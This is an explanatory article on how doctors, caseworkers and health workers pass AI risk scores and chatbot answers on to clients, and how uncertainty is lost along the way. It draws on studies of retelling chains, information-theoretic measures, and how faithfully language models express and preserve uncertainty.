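# What gets lost when professionals pass AI outputs on to clients

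## The path from an AI system to a client

Many people receive AI outputs second-hand. A doctor reads a risk score and tells the patient about it. A caseworker asks a chatbot a benefits question and tells the applicant which income to report. A lawyer reads a prediction about a case before advising someone to settle. Each of these is a *relay*, in which a professional restates, edits or forwards an AI output to a client. The *professional* is the human intermediary, who may be a hospital consultant or a village health worker with a few weeks of training. The *client* is the person who receives the advice and bears the consequences.

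This has become ordinary in medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice. The headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, American clinicians sent it 270 million queries, often about treatments outside their own specialty, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

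There is much less research on what clinicians then tell their patients. *Risky business* (Walsh, McKillop and colleagues, 2021) noted that patients still received risk estimates mainly through professionals and their organizations. Yet its search of the medical literature, which ended in November 2019, found only ten studies of how the results of predictive algorithms are communicated, one of which followed patients' clinical outcomes.

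### The four steps

A relay has four steps:

1. The system displays an output.
2. The professional interprets it, and decides how far to believe it.
3. The professional restates it to the client, or forwards it.
4. The client understands it in some way, and acts.

In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) break the communication of uncertainty down into who communicates what, in what form, to whom and to what effect. When a professional passes an AI output on to a client, these elements apply twice, first between the system and the professional and then between the professional and the client. A professional who restates the output can pass on only what they took in at the first step.

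A case from rural India shows the whole path. ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, for Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), volunteer community health workers who get three to four weeks of initial training. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (*ASHABot*, 2024) gave it to 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan and interviewed them after two months. Two women in one worker's village feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile, because they had heard of others whose periods became irregular after it. The worker asked the bot, which answered that irregular periods are a temporary side effect and that the injection does not cause infertility. That evening the worker explained this to the two women and showed them the answer, and both came for the injection the next morning.

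The relay plainly worked as persuasion. The researchers interviewed health workers and their supervisors but no clients, so it is unknown whether the women also had a fair picture of the side effects.

An output may also never reach the client. Another worker in the study believed that iron tablets should be taken after the evening meal. The bot's answer was to take them in the morning on an empty stomach, which Ramjee and colleagues count as correct. The worker was unconvinced and asked her supervisor, who shared her belief, and she did not change her mind.

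*Fidelity* is how closely the client's final understanding matches what the output justified, including its uncertainty. A doctor can read a result out word for word and still achieve little fidelity if the patient takes "30%" to mean "probably", and a loose paraphrase may do better. Fidelity is measured against what the output *justified*, so a professional who adds a warning that an overconfident answer lacked raises fidelity.

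### What professionals pass on

The simplest kind of output is a numerical risk score. The CRASH calculator, for example, takes the details of a patient with traumatic brain injury and returns a percentage. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which CRASH gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability by six months. The professional has to put that figure into words and decide what to do about it.

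With a category flag, somebody has chosen a cut-off in advance, and the system displays "high risk", or a recommendation, when the score passes it. Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, asked 18 patients and 8 health professionals, along with developers, about a tool that predicts depression after childbirth. The tool recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%. One health professional imagined being a nurse with a patient at 32%: "But what do I do with this information?" Patients had trouble understanding what the percentages meant in practice and why the cut-off was set where it was. A nurse would know what to do sooner from a flag with a clear instruction than from a score, but the flag would look the same for a patient at 32% and a patient at 90%.

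Chatbots and AI search tools produce free-text answers. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from SNAP, the American food assistance program, in which a client asks which kinds of income to report and the caseworker consults a chatbot before replying. AI summaries of research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians in the American Medical Association survey used, are also free text. A free-text answer may come without a figure for its reliability. Any doubt is then expressed only in words such as "may" or "usually", which a paraphrase can easily drop. ASHABot answered 16.4% of the health workers' questions with only "I don't know".

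When an AI system drafts a message to a client, the professional only has to check it. In the same physician survey, 19% used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. If the doctor changes nothing, the patient reads exactly what the AI wrote. If the draft leaves out a caveat, the patient won't see it unless the doctor notices the omission, which is harder than noticing a mistake.

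### An 84-year-old patient

A hypothetical 84-year-old patient is considering an operation that is hard to recover from and whose benefits come only over several years. The doctor enters the patient's details into a prediction tool, which displays a 30% risk of death within five years, an interval of 18% to 45%, and a note that its developers tested it on few patients over 80.

The 30% is a *point estimate*, a single best guess. The range from 18% to 45% is an *uncertainty interval*, which shows how far off the estimate could be. The note about age is a *caveat*, a stated condition or limit on the output.

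A tool's *calibration* also matters, though no single patient's result can reveal it. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of all the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of dying within five years, about 30% do. Calibration can fail when a model is used on new patients. Riley and colleagues describe a check of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among women given a risk of 20%, the actual risk was somewhere between 25% and 45%. A tool can also be well calibrated across all its patients but wrong for the oldest, if there were too few of them to affect the average.

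The 84-year-old faces two uncertainties that are easy to confuse. One is about what will happen. For a 30% risk, Riley and colleagues suggest saying, in effect, that of 100 people with the patient's characteristics, the model predicts 70 will be alive at five years and 30 will not. Even if the 30% estimate were perfect, nobody could tell the patient which group they will be in.

The other uncertainty is about the estimate itself. Perhaps the right figure is 18 people out of 100, or 45. This doubt comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. Statisticians can gauge it by rebuilding the model thousands of times on random resamples of the original patients and recording how much one person's estimated risk changes. Riley and colleagues did this for two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. The model built on 500 patients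 gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Without the interval, a reader can't tell that the 24% is less certain than a figure from the model built on more patients.

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish what we *can't know*, such as the outcome of a future event (aleatory uncertainty), from what we *don't know* but could in principle find out (epistemic uncertainty). They also separate direct uncertainty about a number, which an interval can express, from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying evidence, which usually appears as a list of caveats.

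The doctor needs the caveat as well as the interval. Some intervals come from checks like the one on the breast cancer model, which group patients only by the risk the model gave them. If the 18% to 45% came from such a check, it describes everyone with a score of 30%. Most of them may be far younger than 84, and the doctor would learn that only from the caveat.

Here is one way the output could reach the patient.

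| Step | What is there |
|---|---|
| The system displays | 30% risk of death within five years; interval 18% to 45%; tested on few patients over 80 |
| The doctor interprets | About 30%, which is on the high side |
| The doctor restates | "The computer says you are high risk" |
| The patient understands and acts | "I don't have long", and turns the operation down |

Nobody lied, and the doctor's sentence is defensible as a summary, but it omits the interval, the warning about age, and the fact that 70 people in 100 would be alive in five years. The patient now has to guess what the risk refers to and what period it covers.

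Rewording an output can also add meaning. "You are high risk" turns a statement about a group into one about a person. In a workshop reported by *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* (2023), a researcher distinguished a risk, which describes what happens to a group of similar patients, from saying "this is what's going to happen to you". "The computer says" adds authority. Wadhwa et al. (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, cite earlier findings that community health workers valued AI outputs because these legitimized their advice to patients, even when the workers could not follow the explanations. A bare label may also do harm. In chronic pain, where expectations affect how patients fare, *Artificial intelligence-based prognostic modeling in temporomandibular disorders and chronic orofacial pain* (2026) warns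 that a plain "high risk" prediction can feed catastrophic thinking in vulnerable patients.

Warnings about uncertainty can also get lost when no AI system is involved. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The confidential intelligence assessments had contained warnings about the limits of the evidence. An official review later found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the public document had not made those warnings clear enough. The people who assessed the uncertainty had different aims from those who published the conclusions, as is common when information is passed on.

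### What counts as a loss

A client can be better off receiving an AI output through a professional than receiving it directly. Gosciak and colleagues study caseworkers partly because trained professionals can stop a wrong or harmful answer before it reaches a client, though how reliably they do so has to be tested by experiment. Professionals also have information that the system was never given. One of the nurse-midwives who supervised the ASHAs was asked through the bot how long a pregnant woman can safely walk. She would not give a general answer because it depends on the pregnancy, and a high-risk case may need bed rest.

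The patients Benda and colleagues interviewed wanted a professional to interpret AI outputs for them, but they disagreed about when patients should see the results. One thought a patient should come in and have everything explained. Another preferred to see the result online first, to have time to think before the appointment.

Professionals can help clients by leaving out some detail. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (2011) mentions a calculator that gave a 55-year-old woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer as 5.05399%. The study found that people believed risks more readily and remembered them better when they were given as whole numbers. A doctor who rounds the woman's risk to "about 5%" makes it easier for her to believe and remember.

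Still, intermediaries have their own interests and beliefs. *Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (Orii, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with young women and pharmacy staff about a contraceptive advice app, which the paper does not describe as AI. Pharmacists could extend the app's reach to women who struggled with the language or the device. But at key moments, the pharmacists' personal beliefs and priorities conflicted with those of the women they served. A professional may therefore judge something irrelevant when it is what the client cares about most.

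Information is lost when a professional leaves out what the client needed for the decision. That varies from one client to the next, so counting missing words or figures would be a poor way to measure the loss. Riley and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might find the whole range low enough to skip a biopsy. A healthy man of 40, with decades of life at stake, might focus on the 10% and ask for more tests. Leaving out the interval would therefore matter much more for the younger man's decision than for the older man's.

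This is partly why Riley and colleagues, who want every prediction model to indicate its uncertainty, do not tell doctors to pass that uncertainty on to every patient. It can confuse or frighten people, and some do not want to know it. The patient groups they consulted, however, generally wanted to hear how uncertain their own predictions were. One member recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival", with no mention of AI, and now wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought an interval might have led to different treatment.

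The 84-year-old needed to hear the interval if they would accept the operation at an 18% risk but refuse it at 45%. In that case, they also needed to know how few people of that age the developers had tested. If they would refuse the operation at either risk, they lost nothing by not hearing the interval.

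## How loss in retelling is measured

Whether the 84-year-old lost anything by not hearing the interval depended on what they would have done with it. Comparing ways of retelling an output requires a measure that works across many clients. Information theory and weather forecasting each provide one.

### A limit on any retelling

Call the client's eventual outcome X, the output on the screen Y, and what the professional tells the client Z. The *mutual information* between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the professional's words depend only on the output, then:

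I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A retelling based only on an AI's output cannot carry more information about the outcome than the output did, a result known as the *data processing inequality*. It can carry as much. A doctor who turns "30%" into "30 out of 100 people like you" loses nothing, because the patient could work back to the original figure. If the doctor says "high risk" instead, the patient cannot recover that figure.

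The exception is a professional who adds their own knowledge. Suppose the doctor has watched the 84-year-old struggle to get out of a chair, and the prediction tool has no data on this. What the doctor says then depends on both the output and this extra knowledge, K, so the limit rises to I(X;Y,K), the information that the two carry together. The patient may learn more from the doctor than from the output alone, but only if K bears on the outcome. A doctor who overrides a good score with a baseless hunch leaves the patient worse informed.

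The inequality limits what the professional's words can contain, but clients rarely take in everything a message contains. So the inequality doesn't imply that clients would be better informed if they read the AI output themselves.

### Four groups of patients

Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool sorts patients into four groups of equal size, with risks of 5%, 15%, 25% and 75%. The average risk is 30%. For someone who knows only that average, the uncertainty about whether a given patient will have the bad outcome is

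−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.88 bits.

The same formula gives 0.29, 0.61, 0.81 and 0.81 bits for the four groups, or 0.63 on average. The full score therefore carries 0.88 − 0.63 = 0.25 bits of information about the outcome.

Now the professional merges the two lower groups into "low", with an average risk of 10%, and the two upper groups into "high", with an average risk of 50%. This is *coarsening*, the replacement of a detailed score with fewer categories. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits for "low" and 1 bit for "high", an average of 0.73, so the labels carry only about 0.15 bits of information, two-fifths less than the original four groups. Nearly all of that loss comes from "high", which groups patients at 25% risk with patients at 75%.

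Mutual information depends on which distinctions survive the retelling, not on how the client interprets them. If clients thought that "high" meant safe and "low" meant dangerous, the labels would still carry 0.15 bits, because a listener who knew what the labels meant could recover that information.

The *Brier score* depends on what clients believe. It is the average, over all clients, of the squared difference between the probability a client has in mind and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A patient who believes 75% contributes 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. If every patient in a group believes 75% and the event happens to three-quarters of them, the score is 0.1875.

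| What clients hear | Information about the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.25 bits | 0.1375 |
| "Low" or "high", understood as 10% and 50% | 0.15 bits | 0.17 |
| "Low" or "high", understood as 20% and 75% | 0.15 bits | 0.206 |
| The 30% average, for everyone | 0 bits | 0.21 |

The exact score improves on the average by 0.0725. Clients who get labels instead and understand them perfectly keep a little over half of that improvement. Clients who take "low" to mean 20% and "high" to mean 75% keep about 5% of it, even though the professional has said nothing false. These figures are invented, and they don't show where clinics draw the line between labels or how people interpret them. But the example shows that a client can lose as much from misunderstanding a label as from getting a label instead of the exact score.

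Neither measure captures doubt about the estimate. A client who believes 30% gets the same Brier score whether they think the figure is solid or a rough guess based on data from few people their age. To measure that doubt, researchers have to ask listeners how much they trust what they heard.

### Passing a risk down a line of people

Psychologists have long studied retelling with *diffusion chains*, in which one person passes a message to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used them to study how people pass on information about the risks of triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed and about which the participants knew almost nothing.

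The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan. The experimenters then shut down the computer and brought in a second person, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on down the chain. The experimenters ran 15 chains of seven to twelve people and analyzed up to the first ten people in each.

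The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information in the transcripts and tracked each one down the chains. In the chain they present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen of them reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across all 15 chains, a piece of information was most likely to disappear in the first two positions. After that, its chance of disappearing settled at about 20% per retelling. No type of information, whether side effects or personal anecdotes, survived noticeably better than the others.

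The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

Retelling preserved the tone of the message better than its content. Moussaïd and colleagues had two people label every sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones, so the messages grew more alarming as they got shorter. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and amplify the alarming ones, and less worried people tended to do the reverse. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, and people reported their views only after the conversations, so the conversations may have shaped those views.

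Listeners, in turn, moved towards the tone of what they heard. The researchers modeled this as:

new concern = old concern + s × (negative share of the message − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1, and the negative share leaves out neutral statements. The influence factor, s, would be 0 for someone who ignores the message and 1 for someone who adopts its tone completely. The researchers estimated s at 0.45 from the experiment. In the model, a listener whose concern is 0.4 moves to 0.58 after hearing a message that is 80% negative, and then slants the next message to match. When the researchers simulated long chains, even a balanced message often became strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, and in groups of like-minded people it came to match the group's initial view.

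Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, tested one step in the chain of retelling. They had 146 people state their level of concern, read the same articles about triclosan, and write a message informing someone else. This design makes the influence of the teller's views easier to see. People who were more worried at the start wrote more negative messages (correlation 0.29). The influence factor for the articles was 0.43, close to the earlier estimate.

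That was for the participants who were not under stress. The other half had just taken a test of public speaking and mental arithmetic in front of an audience. The articles influenced them much less, with a factor of 0.23, and their messages were less negative. So the same articles led to different messages because of stress that had nothing to do with triclosan.

### Giving people the original again

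One possible remedy is to show people the source as well as the retelling. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested this with 14 chains of written messages, each eight people long. Half the chains were about nuclear energy, which people tend to dread because they see its accidents as catastrophic and beyond their control. The other half were about food additives, which people dread less. Each chain began with four documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. The chain split into two branches at the sixth person, who read only the fifth person's message in one branch and also read the original documents in the other.

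Rereading the originals made the messages more accurate. The distortion rate at that position was 20%, compared with 61% in the other branch, and people added far more new statements. But for nuclear energy, the messages were still significantly more negative than those at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than messages from people who had read only the retelling. With seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, it suggests that a client who receives both a doctor's gloomy summary and the printout may get the facts right but still take on the doctor's pessimism.

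Negative statements made up 74% of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about food additives. This difference is relevant to medicine, where many predictions concern death or cancer.

### How far a consultation resembles a chain

None of these experiments involved an AI output or a professional. A professional usually relays an output to a client in one retelling, so the loss at the first link matters more than the drift that builds up over ten people. In the triclosan chains, information disappeared fastest at that first link. However, the first person in each chain had to remember six articles with the computer switched off, while a doctor usually has a single result and can look at it while talking.

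Professionals also have training and explain the same kind of result many times. Jagiello and Hills found that people who knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages, though the effect was clear only for food additives. The cutoff for their most knowledgeable third was roughly the level of someone who had read five articles or one book, so the finding is weak evidence about cardiologists. Training also does not remove a professional's own views, as the Kenyan pharmacists showed. A surgeon who thinks that people of 84 should rarely have major operations could slant an explanation of a 30% risk in the same way as a worried participant slanted the news about triclosan.

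An experiment with one teller and one listener comes closer. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had 540 Americans listen to spoken forecasts about house prices in a city and the revenue of a retailer, then record voice messages passing them on. Some forecasts predicted a rise and others a fall. Some speakers sounded reliable, with firm wording or respectable sources, while others admitted they were not at all confident. Tellers had a better chance of winning $20 if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did, so they had a reason to pass on the doubts. Another 1,510 people heard either the originals or the retellings, and estimated what the original speaker had predicted and how likely that prediction was to be roughly right.

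Loss here means how much less a difference in the original changes listeners' beliefs when they hear a retelling instead. Among people who heard the originals, switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations. Among those who heard retellings, it moved them by 0.88, a loss of about a third of the information. For reliability, the shift fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 90%. This is close to a measure of fidelity because it compares what listeners believe with what the original would have led them to believe.

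Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones less so, until listeners could barely tell them apart. It did not make listeners more sceptical overall. If the same happens in a consultation, a 30% risk based on thousands of 84-year-olds will sound much like a 30% risk based on a handful.

When Graeber and colleagues questioned them afterwards, the tellers knew how reliable the speaker was about as well as people who had just heard the original. On average, they also rated reliability as important to pass on as the forecast. Yet even when the researchers explicitly paid them equally for both, they lost about 70% of the information on reliability, against 30% for the forecast. Reliability doesn't seem to have come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the recording screen to communicate both removed the difference.

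The main result also held when the forecasts gave a percentage and a percentage level of confidence, which is more like a risk score with an interval. In a later version of *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) report that the loss of information about reliability was more than twice the loss of the claim, down from about three times in the earlier version. They add that this loss made listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

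These tellers were still untrained people talking to strangers through a recorder, so their listeners could not ask "How sure are you?" as a patient can. But Graeber and colleagues found that in a large collection of everyday British conversations, people requesting information almost never explicitly asked how reliable it was.

### Following an output from screen to client

A complete study of a relay would follow the same output through all four steps. A limited search found no study that does this.

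The closest study is *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026), which studied 76 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For about half of them, chosen at random, doctors could open a machine-learning estimate of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. The doctors were free to show it to patients, and their training advised them to consider discussing high scores. Over 12 months, 14 of 36 patients in this group (39%) recalled a conversation about treatment options if the transplant failed, compared with 16 of 40 (40%) in the group without the tool.

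The tool predicted transplant failure well, but most of the doctors rarely looked at it. One reported using it at every visit, and the rest at 30% of visits or fewer. It sat in a separate tab and gave no alerts, and some doctors saw no immediate use for it. Much of the information was therefore lost before anyone interpreted it. The trial was smaller than planned, and conversations in the comparison group were far more common than the 10–15% the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers asked patients whether a conversation took place but did not test what patients understood about their risk.

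*They are saying it's high, but I think it's quite low* (Cowap, Riley and colleagues, 2024) examined results from conventional calculators and followed them further, to what patients understood. It drew on video recordings of health checks at 12 general practices in England, where staff tell patients their risk of a heart attack or stroke. Within four weeks of the checks, the researchers interviewed 40 of the patients and played back clips of their own appointments. One woman's practitioner had passed on her 6% risk unchanged. She said she understood the figure but explained it as "out of 100 people you know 1 in 6", so the loss occurred in her interpretation rather than in the practitioner's retelling.

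In earlier interviews from the same project, practitioners seemed confident in delivering ten-year risks but did not understand them well, and used them mainly to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. The later study was designed to explore how patients think, so it can't show how common each misunderstanding is.

Other studies examine single steps in the retelling. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that some participants testing a tool for scheduling nurses' shifts mistook the band of uncertainty around a forecast for the forecast itself. In *AdvisorX* (2025), university advisers who reviewed a chatbot's draft replies to students often found hedges such as "may" unhelpful or misleading, which gives them a reason to delete them. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dutch Breast Cancer Surveillance Decision Aid* examined what professionals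 say aloud, using audio recordings of consultations that included personalized risk estimates. Clinicians followed the basic guidelines on communicating risk but did not always make clear which outcome the figure referred to. Patients and clinicians discussed the figures so little that misunderstandings probably went unnoticed.

Findings about separate steps can't simply be added together, because errors sometimes cancel out. For example, a doctor might tell a patient from the 25% group in the worked example that they are at "high risk", a label that covers patients with an average risk of 50%. If the patient tends to discount warnings, they might take this to mean about one in four, which is right, even though a study of either step alone would have counted an error.

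## What AI outputs say about their own uncertainty

The hypothetical tool that assessed the 84-year-old displayed an interval and a warning about age as well as the 30%. Most real tools give the professional much less. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems that learn from data and support medical decisions in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They included systems that clinicians used, that researchers had validated in practice, or that developers had made publicly available. Their search ended in spring 2024, so newer systems may show more.

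Of the 130 systems, 90 expressed some uncertainty, but 68 of those gave only a bare probability, such as "risk = 70%". This conveys uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but not about the 70% itself. Some of the other 22 used rows of icons or natural frequencies, which state a risk as a count of people, such as 10 out of 100. These make the probability easier to grasp but don't show how far off it could be. Gray and colleagues cite only six systems that displayed an interval, four around a probability and two around another kind of score.

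A probability given without explanation can leave it unclear what the figure refers to. BASH-GN is a public tool for sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. When Gray and colleagues entered the details of a 54-year-old woman, it returned "30.9% - low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnea, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that she has episodes during 31% of her sleep. A doctor also couldn't tell whether the range around the figure was 29% to 33% or 5% to 95%. Gray and colleagues argue that if it was 5% to 95%, the doctor should not rely on the tool at all.

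Only one of the 130 development teams tested how its tool's expression of uncertainty affected decisions. The tool could return "unsure", and the team checked whether this reduced the number of missed cases.

### Why similar models disagree about one patient

Two models can look equally accurate overall and still give the same patient different risks, because accuracy is an average over many patients. Suppose they agree on 990 patients out of 1,000 and differ only on the ten who are over 80. The true risk for those ten is 30%, but one model gives them 20% and the other 45%. The models' expected Brier scores would differ by only about 0.0001, too little for an ordinary validation study to detect. Yet an 84-year-old might accept an operation based on the first model's figure and refuse it based on the second's.

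Such disagreements arise partly because a model depends on which patients happened to be in its data. Riley and colleagues examine how much the predictions would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population. They would change more with small samples, with many candidate predictors, and for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics. In simulations with one real predictor and ten irrelevant ones, models developed from different small samples could estimate the same person's risk at almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. Gray and colleagues point out that developers can also produce quite different models from the same records if they clean the data differently or select a different algorithm.

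The method of rebuilding a model on random resamples, mentioned earlier, is called *bootstrapping*. For a model built on 500 patients, it works like this:

1. Draw 500 patients at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing. Some patients will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original development.
3. Enter one patient's details into the new model and record the risk.
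4. Repeat thousands of times, then take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded risks.

Riley and colleagues rebuilt their small heart attack model 10,000 times to get the 8% to 58% interval described earlier.

The rebuilt models can also change the best guess. In another example, a man would choose a biopsy at a 5% risk. A prostate cancer model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average across the rebuilt models is 4.7%.

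If the original patients were unlike those in the clinic, bootstrapping can't detect it, because every rebuilt model will have the same fault. The interval may then be narrow but wrong. Still, bootstrapping can reveal which patients a model works poorly for. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicted which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were less certain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

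A doctor usually can't work out the interval if the tool doesn't display it, because most models let users calculate only a single figure. Recovering the interval requires the original data, the rebuilt models or other details from the developers. The CRASH calculator displays an interval, which runs from 47.7% to 69.3% for the 54-year-old with a 59% risk, but IMPACT, another calculator for brain injury, doesn't.

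### Whether patients should see the interval

Riley and colleagues leave this to the doctor, because an interval adds a second kind of doubt to a figure that patients may already find hard to interpret. They also note that the international collaboration that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution, partly because researchers don't yet know how best to explain such uncertainty.

By contrast, a group of patient representatives they consulted on Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, concluded that doctors should include uncertainty intervals when they explain treatment choices. One member considered it "ethically mandatory" to give patients this information if they ask, but accepted that some would rather not know and that the interval may not matter when there is only one possible treatment. So the two sides differ mainly on whether the doctor should raise the subject unprompted.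 People who join such groups may also want more information than most patients do.

### The confidence in a chatbot's wording

A language model's answer often comes without a numerical estimate of its reliability, so the professional has to judge its reliability from the wording. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes a model's intrinsic uncertainty from its linguistic uncertainty, which is the doubt its words convey. The wording is *faithful* when the two match.

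Researchers usually estimate a model's intrinsic uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly. Suppose a chatbot states a drug dose without hedging, but 8 of its next 20 answers contradict it. Its internal confidence is then 60%, while its wording conveys nearly 100%. A model can also give the same wrong dose all 20 times, and wording that matched its confidence would not help a doctor catch that error.

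*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT had to identify the sources of news excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Later that year, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared how confident models' wording was with how often their answers were right. On one set of hard factual questions, the average gap between the two for GPT-5 mini was 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34 points.

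Stronger models also express their uncertainty imperfectly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) scored how well models' expressed confidence matched their internal confidence on ten sets of questions, with 1 being a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to make their hedging more faithful. Models released since then may do better.

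The same researchers trained small open models to express their uncertainty. Each model learned to attach a confidence score to every sentence, and the training rewarded scores that matched how consistently the model gave that answer. Good responses got extra weight when the model had correctly judged how well its scores would match. A second language model then turned the scores into suitable hedges. Although the training used 2,000 examples from a single set of factual questions, the average across all ten sets rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Both beat the large commercial models on this measure. But the trained Llama model was right only 41% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-5, so a professional using it would get a better indication of the model's uncertainty but less accurate answers.

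A professional could perhaps learn what a particular model's hedges mean, as nurses learn that one doctor's "probably" means "almost certainly", but only if the model uses them consistently enough. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency. They calculated each model's average internal confidence when it used a given hedge, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.11 for questions from the same set and 0.26 for questions from other sets.

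Different hedges also tended to stand for similar levels of confidence. The difference between hedging and not hedging largely explained why most models' rankings of their hedges seemed consistent from one set of questions to another. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A doctor who reads "possibly" in an AI answer therefore has some reason to check the answer, but can't assume that the word signals more doubt than "probably".

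A model could instead decline to answer when unsure, as ASHABot did with some of the health workers' questions. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and is about as good as current models at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Language models that explain risk scores

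A hospital could also use a language model to put another system's risk score into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They simulated 100 predictions with different levels of risk and uncertainty, and gave the models 100 estimates of the risk for each one. The estimates were close together for some predictions and widely spread for others. The models chose one of seven phrases for the risk, such as "very likely", and one of seven for the uncertainty, such as "highly uncertain". The researchers scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with 1 as a perfect score.

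GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for risk but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and none of the nine models scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. They kept using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. For example, two of the simulated predictions had a most likely risk of 25%, but one had a 95% interval of about 22% to 28% and the other about 15% to 39%. A doctor who reads "somewhat certain" can't tell which interval it describes. The models did no better when the prompt gave them exact figures for the risk and its uncertainty, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

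The scoring was somewhat harsh because it penalized models for never using extreme phrases, even though avoiding them may be sensible caution. With a different measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for risk.

### Summaries that drop the doubt

Professionals can also use language models to shorten or simplify documents for clients. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested how this affects phrases such as "possible pneumonia". They gave 1,200 clinical documents to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, none of which was its maker's most capable model. The documents contained 9,184 findings marked with a level of certainty.

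When the models rewrote the documents for patients, they omitted more than half of these findings. They preserved the level of certainty in only 34–39% of those they kept, turned 43–45% into definite statements, and added doubt to only 1–2%. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share preserved to 43–48%. The instruction worked better in summaries for clinicians, where the share rose from 43–46% to 56–63%. So the patients' versions lost more of the doubt, although patients are less able to judge the evidence for themselves.

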